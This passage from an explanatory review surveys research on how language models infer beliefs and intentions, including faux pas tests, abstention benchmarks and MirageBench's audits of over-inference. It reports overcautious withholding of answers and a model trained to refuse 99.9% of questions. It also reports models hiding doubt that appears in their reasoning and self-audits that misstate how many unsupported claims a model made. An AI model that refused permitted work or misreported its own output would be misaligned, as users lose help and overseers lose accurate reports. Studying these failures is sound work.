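The size of the gap also depends on the test. For the same Llama model, Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour, a gap of about 50 points instead of 70. Saxena and colleagues found gaps of at most 8.5 points on another set of stories, OpenToM. They tested only three fairly small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), so their figures may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

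### Who heard what in a conversation

Real messages often involve several people who come and go. FANToM, a 2023 test by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, uses small talk in which someone may leave, miss information and come back. The model must say what that person believes, who has access to the missed information, and who could answer a question about it. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all these questions correctly. GPT-4 did this for 12.3% of scenarios, compared with 87.5% for graduate students.

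In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%, with GPT-5.5 at 67.4%. These are the newest frontier models in the experiments described here, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. The improvement since 2023 is too large to be explained by the changes in method, but the size of the remaining gap between models and people is less certain. The human score comes from the original study, whereas the rerun used 174 of the original 870 question sets and replaced the text-matching rules for grading answers with a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano.

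The newer models did much better at choosing between two descriptions of a belief than at listing everyone who knew something. In one conversation, Nathaniel arrives after Josue has described volunteering in a village in Ecuador. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about it, apparently because Josue had told "the group". This is the same mistake as assuming that the colleague has heard about the manager's plan.

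GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake, under-inference, by underestimating what a character knew. In another conversation, Cash hears Tatianna explain how she turned a difficulty into a way of helping others, and then hears someone praise her for it. GPT-5.5 required a more explicit sign that Cash had understood this. The next chapter describes a similar failure to draw a conclusion in stories about social blunders.

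Some of the official answers are doubtful too. In one story, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina joins later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One model answered that he thinks she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good a reading. The answer depends on who the characters believe was in the room, as well as who was actually there.

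### Correcting a belief instead of reporting it

So far, the models have had to work out what someone didn't know. They can also make mistakes when a person states a false belief outright, by replacing what the person thinks with what is true.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a test called KaBLE. It starts from 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine, half true and half altered to be false. In one task the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

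Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports results for the 24 models in the published version of the study. GPT-4o gave the right answer for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else. The newer models were right 95% of the time when the believer was called James or Mary, compared with 62.6% when the believer was "I".

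This is fairly reassuring for someone asking about a colleague, but less so for users of an assistant that keeps notes on what they think, because it may record a correction instead of their opinion. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o and R1, and no scores for their successors have appeared.

One explanation is that the question is odd, because people rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. On Grice's account, a cooperative listener would look for another point to the question, most obviously "am I right?" By contrast, "Does James believe it?" is an ordinary comprehension question, which may be partly why models handle it better.

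Nguyen and Salim (2026) found evidence for something like this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models, with 18 different phrasings of the belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The difference was 49 points with "I am certain", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This reversal makes sense if the models were checking the claim instead of reporting the attitude, because they would then be more likely to confirm that someone doubts a claim when the claim is false and the doubt is correct.

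The models' written reasoning also supports this. When it consisted mainly of checking the claim, they answered 25.1% of the questions about false claims correctly, compared with 75.8% otherwise. An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four phrasings, including "I believe" and "I think". So these models could usually report a false belief once the task was clear. Nguyen and Salim didn't test any closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

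### Remembering the script

A model that has seen a story before can also get a character right without inferring anything. Jiang and Ferraro tested this in *Beyond Math* (2026) by removing the speakers' names from television dialogue and asking models who said each line. GPT-4o got 78.2% right. When they replaced the characters' names with names from another culture, so that Sheldon and Amy became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32.0%. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 dropped from about 61% to about 30%. In a small check with human volunteers, renaming changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

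Renaming also made it much harder for models to recognise where a passage came from. GPT-4o could name the source of 98% of the original excerpts but only 40% of those with names from another culture. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models had relied on memorised text. That is probably true, but renaming also blocks a legitimate use of knowledge about the character. Someone who has watched the series knows how Sheldon talks and can use that to recognise a new line as his. A model that doesn't recognise Jie Zhang as Sheldon can't use what it has learned about how Sheldon talks.

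The effect was smaller when models were asked what a character is like. On a test of personality in novels, GPT-4o's score fell only from 56% to 52% and DeepSeek's from 44% to 40%, though Llama's fell from 62% to 46%. All three models are now out of date. Judging personality is closer to inferring an unstated viewpoint than guessing who spoke a line is, so the large drop in speaker guessing probably overstates how much memory matters for such inferences.

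The same worry applies to CharToM-QA, a 2025 test that asks about the minds of characters in classic novels. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on it, where guessing would score 25%. Yang and colleagues suspect that models have already seen many of the books. Training data probably also includes essays and study guides that explain why the characters behave as they do, so a model could repeat a critic's explanation without inferring anything from the passage. The colleague's email has no such commentary, so a good score on classic fiction is weak evidence that a model would read her message well.

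### When a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

If the model has no script to remember, it may rely on what people usually do. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect when a character's behavior contradicts what the story has established about that character. They used 25 pairs of stories, mostly from earlier research on human readers. In one version of the title story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other she never worries about her diet. She orders a cheeseburger and fries in both.

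Six open-weight models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Llama-3.1-70B distinguished the two versions best, giving the coherent ones an average of 6.47 and the contradictory ones 4.61. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B barely distinguished them, with averages of 6.26 and 6.03. All six models assigned the cheeseburger sentence a lower probability after the vegetarian introduction, which shows some sensitivity to the contradiction, but for most of them this made little difference to the rating.

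De Langis and colleagues also compared contradictions of character, such as Mary's cheeseburger, with contradictions of setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert. Measured by the probability they gave the sentence, the models reacted more strongly to contradictions of setting. Human reading times did not differ reliably between the two kinds. One plausible explanation is that models learn about deserts in training but can learn that this Mary doesn't eat meat only from the story. The comparison used 15 contradictions of character and 10 of setting, so it is suggestive at best.

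If the colleague had said earlier in the thread that she argues only in person, her mild message would be much weaker evidence that she has no serious objection. A model that gives more weight to what most people do than to what she said would miss this and read the message as most people would mean it. The models in this experiment were small or have since been replaced, and de Langis and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial ones.

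Asking the model to look harder for contradictions doesn't solve the problem either. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, flagged as odd that a character called Bill did extra workouts before and after his walks.

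## Story experiments: does the model commit when the text leaves room for doubt?

Under-inference, like GPT-5.5's uncertainty about Cash, is easy to miss because an answer that the text doesn't settle the matter sounds careful. It can also be hard to detect from test scores. A low score can result from inventing too much or inferring too little, and a model can score high by giving the same answer to every story.

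### The curtains story

The best-documented case involves older models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models from 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B) with human volunteers on established psychological tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, irony, hints and misdirection. It did worse only on a test that used stories about a *faux pas*, in which someone makes a hurtful remark without realising that it is hurtful.

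In one story, Jill has moved into a new house and just put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says, "I hope you're going to get some new ones." The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Only "No" scored a point.

Both GPT models correctly answered that Jill would be hurt. When they got the question about Lisa wrong, they nearly always answered that the story didn't give enough information. Across all the stories, the GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only 2 of 349 responses.

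Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have failed to infer what the speaker knew. They might have identified the right answer as one possibility but been unable to choose between it and the alternatives. Or they might have identified the most likely answer but failed to commit to it out of excess caution, which the paper calls *hyperconservatism*.

To separate these possible causes of failure, the researchers instead asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. A model that couldn't infer the answer should still fail. A model that couldn't choose should offer several explanations as equally plausible. A model that was only being cautious should now answer correctly, and GPT-4 did so every time. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

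### When the same answer is always right

Every story contained a faux pas, so "didn't know" was always correct, and a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would have scored 100%. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on most of the other tests, had beaten the human volunteers on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run.

Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion ten years later, he meets Amanda from his English class. In the first ending, she tells him she hopes an awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, so she evidently hasn't recognised Michael. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry.

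Each model answered every version 15 times, and 900 people answered one version each. Answers should move from "didn't know" towards "knew" across the three endings, and they did for people and both GPT models. LLaMA2 said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, so the story had some effect on its answers. But its answers to the neutral and "still write poetry" endings didn't differ reliably, though 90 answers per ending may be too few to detect a modest difference. When asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, LLaMA2 always said yes, even when Amanda had only asked about the bar. This is clearer evidence of a habit, and it means LLaMA2 could have earned its perfect score on the original test without using the content of the stories.

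The same experiment also recorded how often each reader declined to choose a side:

| | Speaker seems not to know | Neutral remark | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 usually withheld an answer when the story offered the least evidence, as a careful reader should. But it also withheld one in nearly a fifth of the cases where the speaker seemed to know, which no human reader did.

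### Was "it is unclear" a mistake?

The story never says what Lisa knew. She might have known and been rude, or she might have forgotten. "The story doesn't say" is a natural answer to a yes-or-no question about a fact, and it would be the right answer from a witness in court. The official answer is only what the test's designers and most human readers would say. Strachan and colleagues themselves call GPT-4's replies incorrect "at least when compared against human responses".

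On the other hand, the story gives a good deal of evidence about what Lisa knew, even though it doesn't state it. Hoping that Jill will get "some new ones" makes little sense unless Lisa thinks these are old, and in a house someone has just moved into, she could easily think that the previous owner left them. Best friends also tend not to insult a purchase they know about. If a friend who knew would be a tenth as likely to say this as one who didn't, even odds beforehand would become a chance of about 9% that Lisa knew, which is too low to call "unclear".

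So for someone who wants to know what happened between Lisa and Jill, "it is unclear" was under-inference. "Probably not" would have been better than either "unclear" or a flat "no". Answering "unclear" was still a much milder fault than inventing a reason for Lisa to be cruel, but a scoring rule that gives zero for both doesn't distinguish them.

The reason GPT-4 did not commit is less certain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against hallucination had made it less likely to draw any conclusion without full evidence. This explanation fits the results, but they couldn't test it because they had no access to the training.

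### Newer results on similar stories

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for GPT-4, which scored 92% on an adult version of the faux pas test, though they collected their data in November 2023. In a pilot, the model tended to list several possibilities, so they told it to give the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes. They also counted hedges separately instead of marking them wrong, and found words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of GPT-4's answers.

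The instruction to choose probably helped, as the "more likely" wording had. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because Holl-Etten and colleagues averaged six questions per story, including easier ones about how the victim felt. Their score also left out the test's ten control stories, which had no faux pas, so LLaMA2's tendency to find offence everywhere wouldn't have lowered the score here either.

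Later models do well on the *strange stories*, a test in which the reader explains why someone said something that isn't literally true. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that GPT-5 answered all of them correctly and that Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini came close. In one of the few stories that caused trouble, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour bursts. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but settled on the explanation that the father hadn't noticed the flour, and they lost points for it. That reading is less natural, but the story doesn't rule it out.

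Another of their tests shows how the format of a question can conceal doubt. The question was whether a girl called Ama thought that her boyfriend believed another girl liked him. Claude noted in its reasoning that the story never reveals what Ama really thinks, concluded that the answer was "No", and got full marks. GPT-4 had lost points on the question about Lisa because it expressed much the same doubt openly instead of answering "no".

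*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology. On stories about emotions, desires and non-literal speech, most accuracies were between 80% and 95%. The best models, including GPT-5.1, scored above 80% overall. But each question had four options and the model had to reply with a letter, so GPT-4's kind of caution could hardly appear. None of these three studies put an open question like the one about Lisa to a model from the past year, so it is unclear whether hyperconservatism on faux pas has gone away or the newer tests just don't allow it.

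### Stories without an answer key

For real messages, the opposite problem, settling on one explanation too readily, looks more common. Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about situations with several plausible explanations and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. In one, a woman laughs at everything the user says all evening, then says goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Only 9 of the 72 responses met the researchers' standard for leaving the situation open.

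To meet that strict standard, a response had to acknowledge the uncertainty, avoid settling on one reading, and give no advice that presupposed one. Gemini failed it by saying there was "a strong possibility" that the woman was interested. Laughing all evening is some evidence of interest, so that reply may be a supported inference, slightly overstated. Gemini also failed on a prompt about a friend who hadn't repaid a debt, partly for recommending a gentle conversation to clear things up. Yuan and colleagues objected that this advice treated the debt as an awkwardness the friends could get past. But most people would find out which explanation is true by asking the friend.

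Of the 72 responses, 29 (40%) settled on a single account of what had happened. Twenty of these developed the user's suspicion, and nine replaced it with a different story told just as firmly. Responses developed the user's suspicion more often when users described their own situation than when they described someone else's (36% versus 19%), although the situations were comparable. One person coded the responses, and the models date from early 2025, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

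Fong and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale, with 604 invented episodes and eight open-weight models. In one episode, a friend tells the user in a flat voice, "You should be proud of that achievement," then turns back to her drink. The simulated user first asked for as many explanations as possible, then asked three times what the model thought explained the behaviour, sounding more unsettled each time but adding no new facts about the friend.

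In the first round, the models presented 94% of their explanations only as possibilities. When the user asked what they thought, that fell to 54%, and the models marked 45% as likely. Much of this change is just the models doing what the user asked, since someone who asks for a list should get one. As with the reworded question about Lisa, the models committed when the question invited them to.

It is harder to tell whether repeated requests add anything. The share of explanations offered only as possibilities rose to 74% at the next request and fell to 61% at the last, in which the user said they needed a clear answer. On average, strongly confident explanations were about as rare at the end (4.9%) as at the start (4.8%), but DeepSeek-V3.1's share rose from 2.5% to 18.3%. When Fong and colleagues made the final request on its own, the models were less certain than when it came after the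 earlier exchanges. So the conversation had some effect on confidence, even though it contained no new evidence.

The user's state of mind also affected the explanations. When the user began by describing symptoms of social anxiety, the share of DeepSeek's explanations that were strongly confident reached 27.3% by the last request, and the models as a group favoured readings kinder to the user. It is considerate for a model to adjust its tone to symptoms such as a racing heart, but using them to choose an explanation is over-inferring, because they are not evidence of what the friend thinks.

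### Does training in reasoning make it worse?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025) is the largest test of whether models admit that information is missing. It combines 20 sets of questions, including some that can be answered and more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer definitively. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers count any reply that doesn't answer directly as an *abstention*, whether it says "I don't know", asks for the weight or explains what is missing.

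Two reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of thought, abstained 24% less on average when they should have than the ordinary models they were built from. This happened even in mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. When information was missing from a maths problem, the models often made it up, as with the invented premise in the boycott story. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer.

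Giving one of these models more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable problems, but it got no better at abstaining on unanswerable ones and sometimes got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers, much as right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when not to answer helped both kinds of model.

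Later studies mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Even with a prompt warning that information might be missing, the reasoning versions had more trouble abstaining than answering, whereas the ordinary versions overall did better at abstaining. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept going. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that discouraged reasoning beyond that point, correct abstention improved by 14.7% on average. The training and test questions came from the same collections, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of text, such as a colleague's email.

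*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same pattern in more recent models, using pictures paired with instructions for a robot. GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. Across six leading models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could have meant more than one object. The ambiguous instructions are closer to a short message from a colleague, which is hard to interpret because several readings fit.

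These tests all involve information that is absent from the text. Nothing the user says hints at the dog's weight, whereas Lisa's remark is a clue to what she knew. A model that learned from these tests to abstain whenever a fact is not stated would go back to saying that Lisa's knowledge is unclear.

### Withholding that has little to do with doubt

Models can also abstain for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on logic puzzles whose answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. They chose an irrelevant word almost as often, and one model wrote that it would use such a word, "Cerulean", as a placeholder for uncertainty.

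Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the same puzzles again. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take to show that the models could have answered all along. Guessing alone would get 50%, however, so the result fits models that could solve about a third of these puzzles and guessed the rest. Much of the doubt may have been real, but the models gave the wrong reason for it. They nearly always responded that the puzzle had no answer, when it did.

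Telling a model how confident it must be to answer doesn't reliably help. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with confidence targets like those Kalai and colleagues propose. In one prompt format, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered a model's abstention rate by 5.5 points. The rate changed instead with how the prompt told the model to abstain.

Rewarding a model directly for abstaining can teach it to refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports training models that search for information before they answer. With a small fixed reward for refusing, one model learned to refuse 99.9% of the time. It would score almost perfectly on a test made up only of unanswerable questions.

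### What a test has to contain

Three versions of the colleague's message show why a test needs both kinds of item. Suppose the user asks of each whether she has a serious objection to the draft:

| Message | Best answer | A model that always says "probably not" | A model that always says "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've read your draft. Happy to go with whatever the team decides. I won't be at Thursday's meeting." | Probably not | Right | Wrong |
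| "I won't be at Thursday's meeting." | Can't tell | Wrong | Right |
| "I've read your draft. Please don't send it out until we've talked." | Probably | Wrong | Wrong |

Neither model's answers depend on the messages, and each model gets one out of three right. On a test with only the first message, the model that always says "probably not" would score 100%, as LLaMA2 nearly did on faux pas. The other model would score 100% on a test with only the second. Yuan and colleagues' prompts are all of this second kind, so a model that always said "impossible to tell" and gave no advice would have scored perfectly on them.

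*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that work with images and text, reports separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that does well only on answerable questions commits too readily, while one that does well only on unanswerable ones withholds too much. Separate scores would distinguish most of the failures in this chapter, but detecting LLaMA2's habit would also require answerable items that support opposite answers, like the first and third messages.

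Hedged answers need their own category. Under *AbstentionBench*'s definition, "she probably didn't know" could count as abstaining, because it communicates uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues would count it as committing, because it favours one reading. It would probably have scored zero on the original faux pas test, since Holl-Etten and colleagues report that Strachan's team marked uncertain answers wrong.

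Researchers also have to decide which items should be answered "can't tell", and a vote among human readers may not settle this. In the neutral stories, such as the one where Amanda only asked where the bar was, 91% of people still chose a side. If the majority answer were the standard, GPT-4's "can't tell" would have been wrong on those stories too.

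## Audits that check each claim against the text

An auditor, usually another model, splits the model's answer into single claims about the person and decides whether the evidence supports each one. Unlike a test with an answer key, an audit doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the person thinks, so researchers can audit the long, open-ended answers that users get.

Suppose a model writes of the colleague, "She has read the draft and doesn't object to it, but she resents not being consulted." She states in her message that she has read the draft, but nothing in it supports the claim of resentment. "Doesn't object" is harder to judge, because the message supports only the weaker claim that she probably has no serious objection. An auditor who can only answer yes or no has to pass an overstatement or fail a fairly sensible inference. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a paper on inferring personal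 attributes from what users write, adds a "partial" verdict for claims that the texts support only in a broader or weaker form. An auditor can also run the paper's auditing prompt on a random set of texts instead of the ones cited for a claim. If the random texts pass about as often, the cited texts give the claim little specific support. This check would catch the line about women softening criticism.

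Splitting an answer into claims also involves judgement. "She resents not being consulted" could be one claim, or two if "nobody consulted her" counts separately. In the largest audit so far, GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims per answer when it audited itself, while an outside judge found 12.

### Three facts and six requests

That audit is MirageBench, the source of the four labels that Sun and colleagues use. It has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the model is shown only three remarks by each user. One user, Alex Chen, mentions being a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat that knocked over a coffee. Alex also cooks Italian food and reads science fiction, but the model isn't shown that.

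Each of 12 models answered six requests for every user. They had to write a dating profile, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, write a recommendation letter for a new job, choose a $100 birthday present, describe the user's home, and say what stresses the user most. Standing instructions told the models to be specific and personalized. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, then extracted 143,616 claims about the users and gave each one a label:

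- *Grounded* claims restate what the user said.
- *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further. For example, a user who was still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- *Stereotype* claims rely on a group the user belongs to, such as the claim that a software engineer's flat has a modern, functional design.
- *Fabricated* claims have no basis in the three remarks. One answer had a climber with a cat looking for a partner who shares a passion for adventure.

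The main measure is a simple proportion:

> over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims

The average rate across models was 41.6%. Fabricated claims were about three times as common as stereotypes (31.1% against 10.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest, at 48.7%. The rate was 35.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.5% for GPT-5.5. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer models since.

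What the user asked for made more difference than which model answered:

| Request | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate | Rate without grounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday present | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% | 45% |
| Dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 43% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 52% |
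| Source of stress | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% | 51% |
| Recommendation letter | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% | 55% |
| User's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% | 68% |

Even the worst model on presents (34.2%) had a much lower rate than the best model on homes (52.5%).

The last column, recalculated from the published shares, leaves out grounded claims because a model can lower its rate of unsupported claims by repeating what the user said. Answers about presents often do this. A typical one reminds the user that they mentioned climbing and then suggests a chalk bag. Among claims that went beyond the three remarks, the gap between presents and homes is smaller, and almost half lacked support even for presents.

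The question about stress is the most similar to asking what the colleague thinks, because it asks about a feeling the user hasn't mentioned. On that question, models overreached in 39.8% of their claims, or about half of those that were not restatements. Models might do better with the colleague, because her message at least concerns the draft, whereas a remark about a cat and a coffee reveals very little about stress.

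### Pressure from the genre, and stereotypes

The recommendation letter shows how a request can call for invention. Such letters describe achievements, and the prompt asked for a convincing one. The user's three casual remarks offered almost nothing to include, so the models wrote that the user had shown exceptional leadership or mentored junior colleagues. Only 7.8% of the claims were stereotypes, but 40.4% were fabricated. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the genre rather than to confusion about the user, and the numbers fit that explanation. A person writing such a letter about a near-stranger would also have to make things up or ask for more information.

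When the request was about the user's home, the occupation was often the only clue available, and the share of stereotypes rose to 19.8%, the highest for any request. A request to explain somebody's behaviour probably adds pressure to supply a motive, since readers expect one. A user who asks why the colleague is skipping Thursday's meeting is asking for a motive that her message doesn't give.

MirageBench also measures stereotype substitution by dividing its users into three groups of 50. One group fits common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who does yoga, another defies them, and the third is neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for users who fit a stereotype, 43.9% for neutral users and 37.0% for users who defied one. All 12 models over-inferred less for users who defied a stereotype than for those who fit one, by 4.0 to 10.5 points.

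The models never saw the full profiles, so the difference must come mainly from the three remarks. Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who defies expectations, mentions that a student learned to tie their shoes, that he has knitted his girlfriend a scarf, and that he has just deadlifted 500 pounds. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with a stereotype of a teacher. Such distinctive remarks may also give a model more to write about, which would explain why fabricated claims fell as well (29.4% against 32.1%). If so, the models rely less on stereotypes when the evidence conflicts with them, as a sensible reader would. Less encouragingly, 12.0% of the claims about neutral users were stereotypes, even though these users fit no obvious stereotype.

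### What the 41.6% includes

The headline figure counts correct guesses as over-inference, so it isn't the share of claims that were false. For example, the claim that Alex's flat is modern and functional gets the stereotype label even if it is true.

The rate also includes some claims that most people would accept. In one case a user asked for a weekend itinerary, and both the judge and a human checker labelled "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated because none of the three remarks mentioned travel. But the request is good evidence that the user is planning a trip. Similarly, a person who asks for a dating profile probably wants to meet somebody. Sun and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a deployed system has no special access to what users intend, but they accept that the rule makes the rate an upper bound for requests like these. Their defence isn't very convincing,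 since the system can read the request.

The labels don't reflect confidence either. One prompt asks the model to describe what it *thinks* the user's home looks like, which invites a guess. "Your flat probably has a modern design" is an honest reply, but it gets the same label as it would without "probably."

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model's answers are good. A model that responded to every request by repeating the three remarks would score 0%, for much the same reason that LLaMA2 did so well on faux pas stories. Models with similar rates can also make very different numbers of unsupported claims. GPT-5.4-nano had a slightly higher rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro (37.6% against 35.1%), but it wrote less and made about 2,900 unsupported claims in total, compared with about 4,500 for Gemini.

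These results all depend on one judge. To check it, a person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. When they disagreed, the person was usually stricter. The person thought 14 of the 100 claims the judge had called reasonable were unsupported, but accepted only 6 of the 200 it had called stereotyped or fabricated. Applying the person's standard to the whole test would give an over-inference rate of around 45%, so an over-strict judge doesn't seem to explain the result.

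A check by one person can't show whether people agree with each other. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three people to judge 1,983 attributes that a model had inferred from users' conversations, marking each as accepted, rejected or uncertain. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.314, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The equivalent figure for MirageBench's judge and its human checker was 0.900. The tasks differ, since Zhang and colleagues used long conversations and asked about lasting traits. Even so, the 0.900 may be high because the one checker read the rules the same way the judge did, and other people might agree with the judge less.

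Overgeneralization was the most common problem among the uncertain attributes, accounting for 53.9% of them. For example, the model had concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French. MirageBench's night owl example involves the same kind of inference, from one late night to a habit, but Sun and colleagues present it as a *reasonable* claim. The wording "might be" makes the claim more defensible, but the labels don't account for hedging. In another 16.1%, the model confused the task with the user, for example by taking a fictional cover letter as evidence that the user had five years of experience in marketing.

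A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions. With the human annotators' instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 48% of the attributes that people had found problematic. With a prompt that warned about overgeneralization, it caught 97%, but people had accepted more than half of the attributes it flagged. A different prompt for MirageBench's judge could easily have changed the 41.6% figure a lot. The differences between requests should be more reliable, because the same judge applied the same rules to all six.

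### Listing inferences instead of using them

The same 12 models did far better when Sun and colleagues asked them to list every claim they could reasonably make from the three remarks, mark each one as stated or inferred, and briefly explain why. The judge found errors in 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims, depending on the model. On average, this error rate was 38.6 percentage points lower than the over-inference rate on the six requests.

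Sun and colleagues take this to mean that models can identify unwarranted inferences when asked to, but still make them when they aren't asked. That would resemble the gap in the SimpleToM stories, where models could identify that Mary didn't know about the mould but predicted her behaviour as if she did.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence links, though. In the listing task, the model is asked only for reasonable inferences, isn't writing in a genre that demands details, and can fill its list with restatements. Any of these would lower the error rate even if the explanations had no effect. A human writer would also invent more in a dating profile than in a list of what three remarks imply. The result does show that a high rate on letters and homes isn't a fixed property of the model. A user who asks what can be inferred from the colleague's message, and from which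 words, is making a request closer to the listing prompt.

### Models auditing their own answers

After each of the six requests, the model also had to split its own answer into claims and apply the same four labels. If this self-audit worked, developers could have a model check its conclusions before storing them.

The models' labels of their own claims were useless or misleading for comparing models. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of claims a model labelled as stereotyped or fabricated and the share the outside judge found was −0.60, so models with lower self-labelled rates tended to get higher rates from the judge. Qwen3-8B labelled only 13.0% of its own claims this way, the lowest share of any model, but the judge gave it the highest rate, 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini labelled 20.1%, and the judge found 45.1%. At the other end, Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58.2%, while the judge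 found 43.1%.

Sun and colleagues call this an inversion, but describe it as exploratory because the plausible range for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The correlation also depends heavily on two models. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, it is about −0.33 in the published figures, which could easily be chance with ten models. The safer conclusion is that self-reported rates mostly reflect how strictly a model applies the labels, so a developer choosing between two models learns very little from seeing that one reports fewer unsupported claims.

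The self-audit was more informative within a single model. Each comparison paired two answers by the same model, one with more over-inference than that model's median and one with less. The self-audit gave the worse answer the higher rate in 83% of pairs for Qwen3.6-plus, 80% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and only 58% for Qwen3-8B, where guessing would give 50%.

The measurement ranks whole answers, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a model ranking its own claims. The self-audit and the judge split the answers into claims differently, so their labels couldn't be matched claim by claim. The answers also came from six very different requests, so a model that labelled descriptions of homes more harshly than suggestions for presents would score fairly well, even if it couldn't identify which claims about a particular home lacked support. Someone checking an answer about the colleague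 needs to know which sentences to doubt, and this test doesn't show that a self-audit can identify them.

### What builds up in memory

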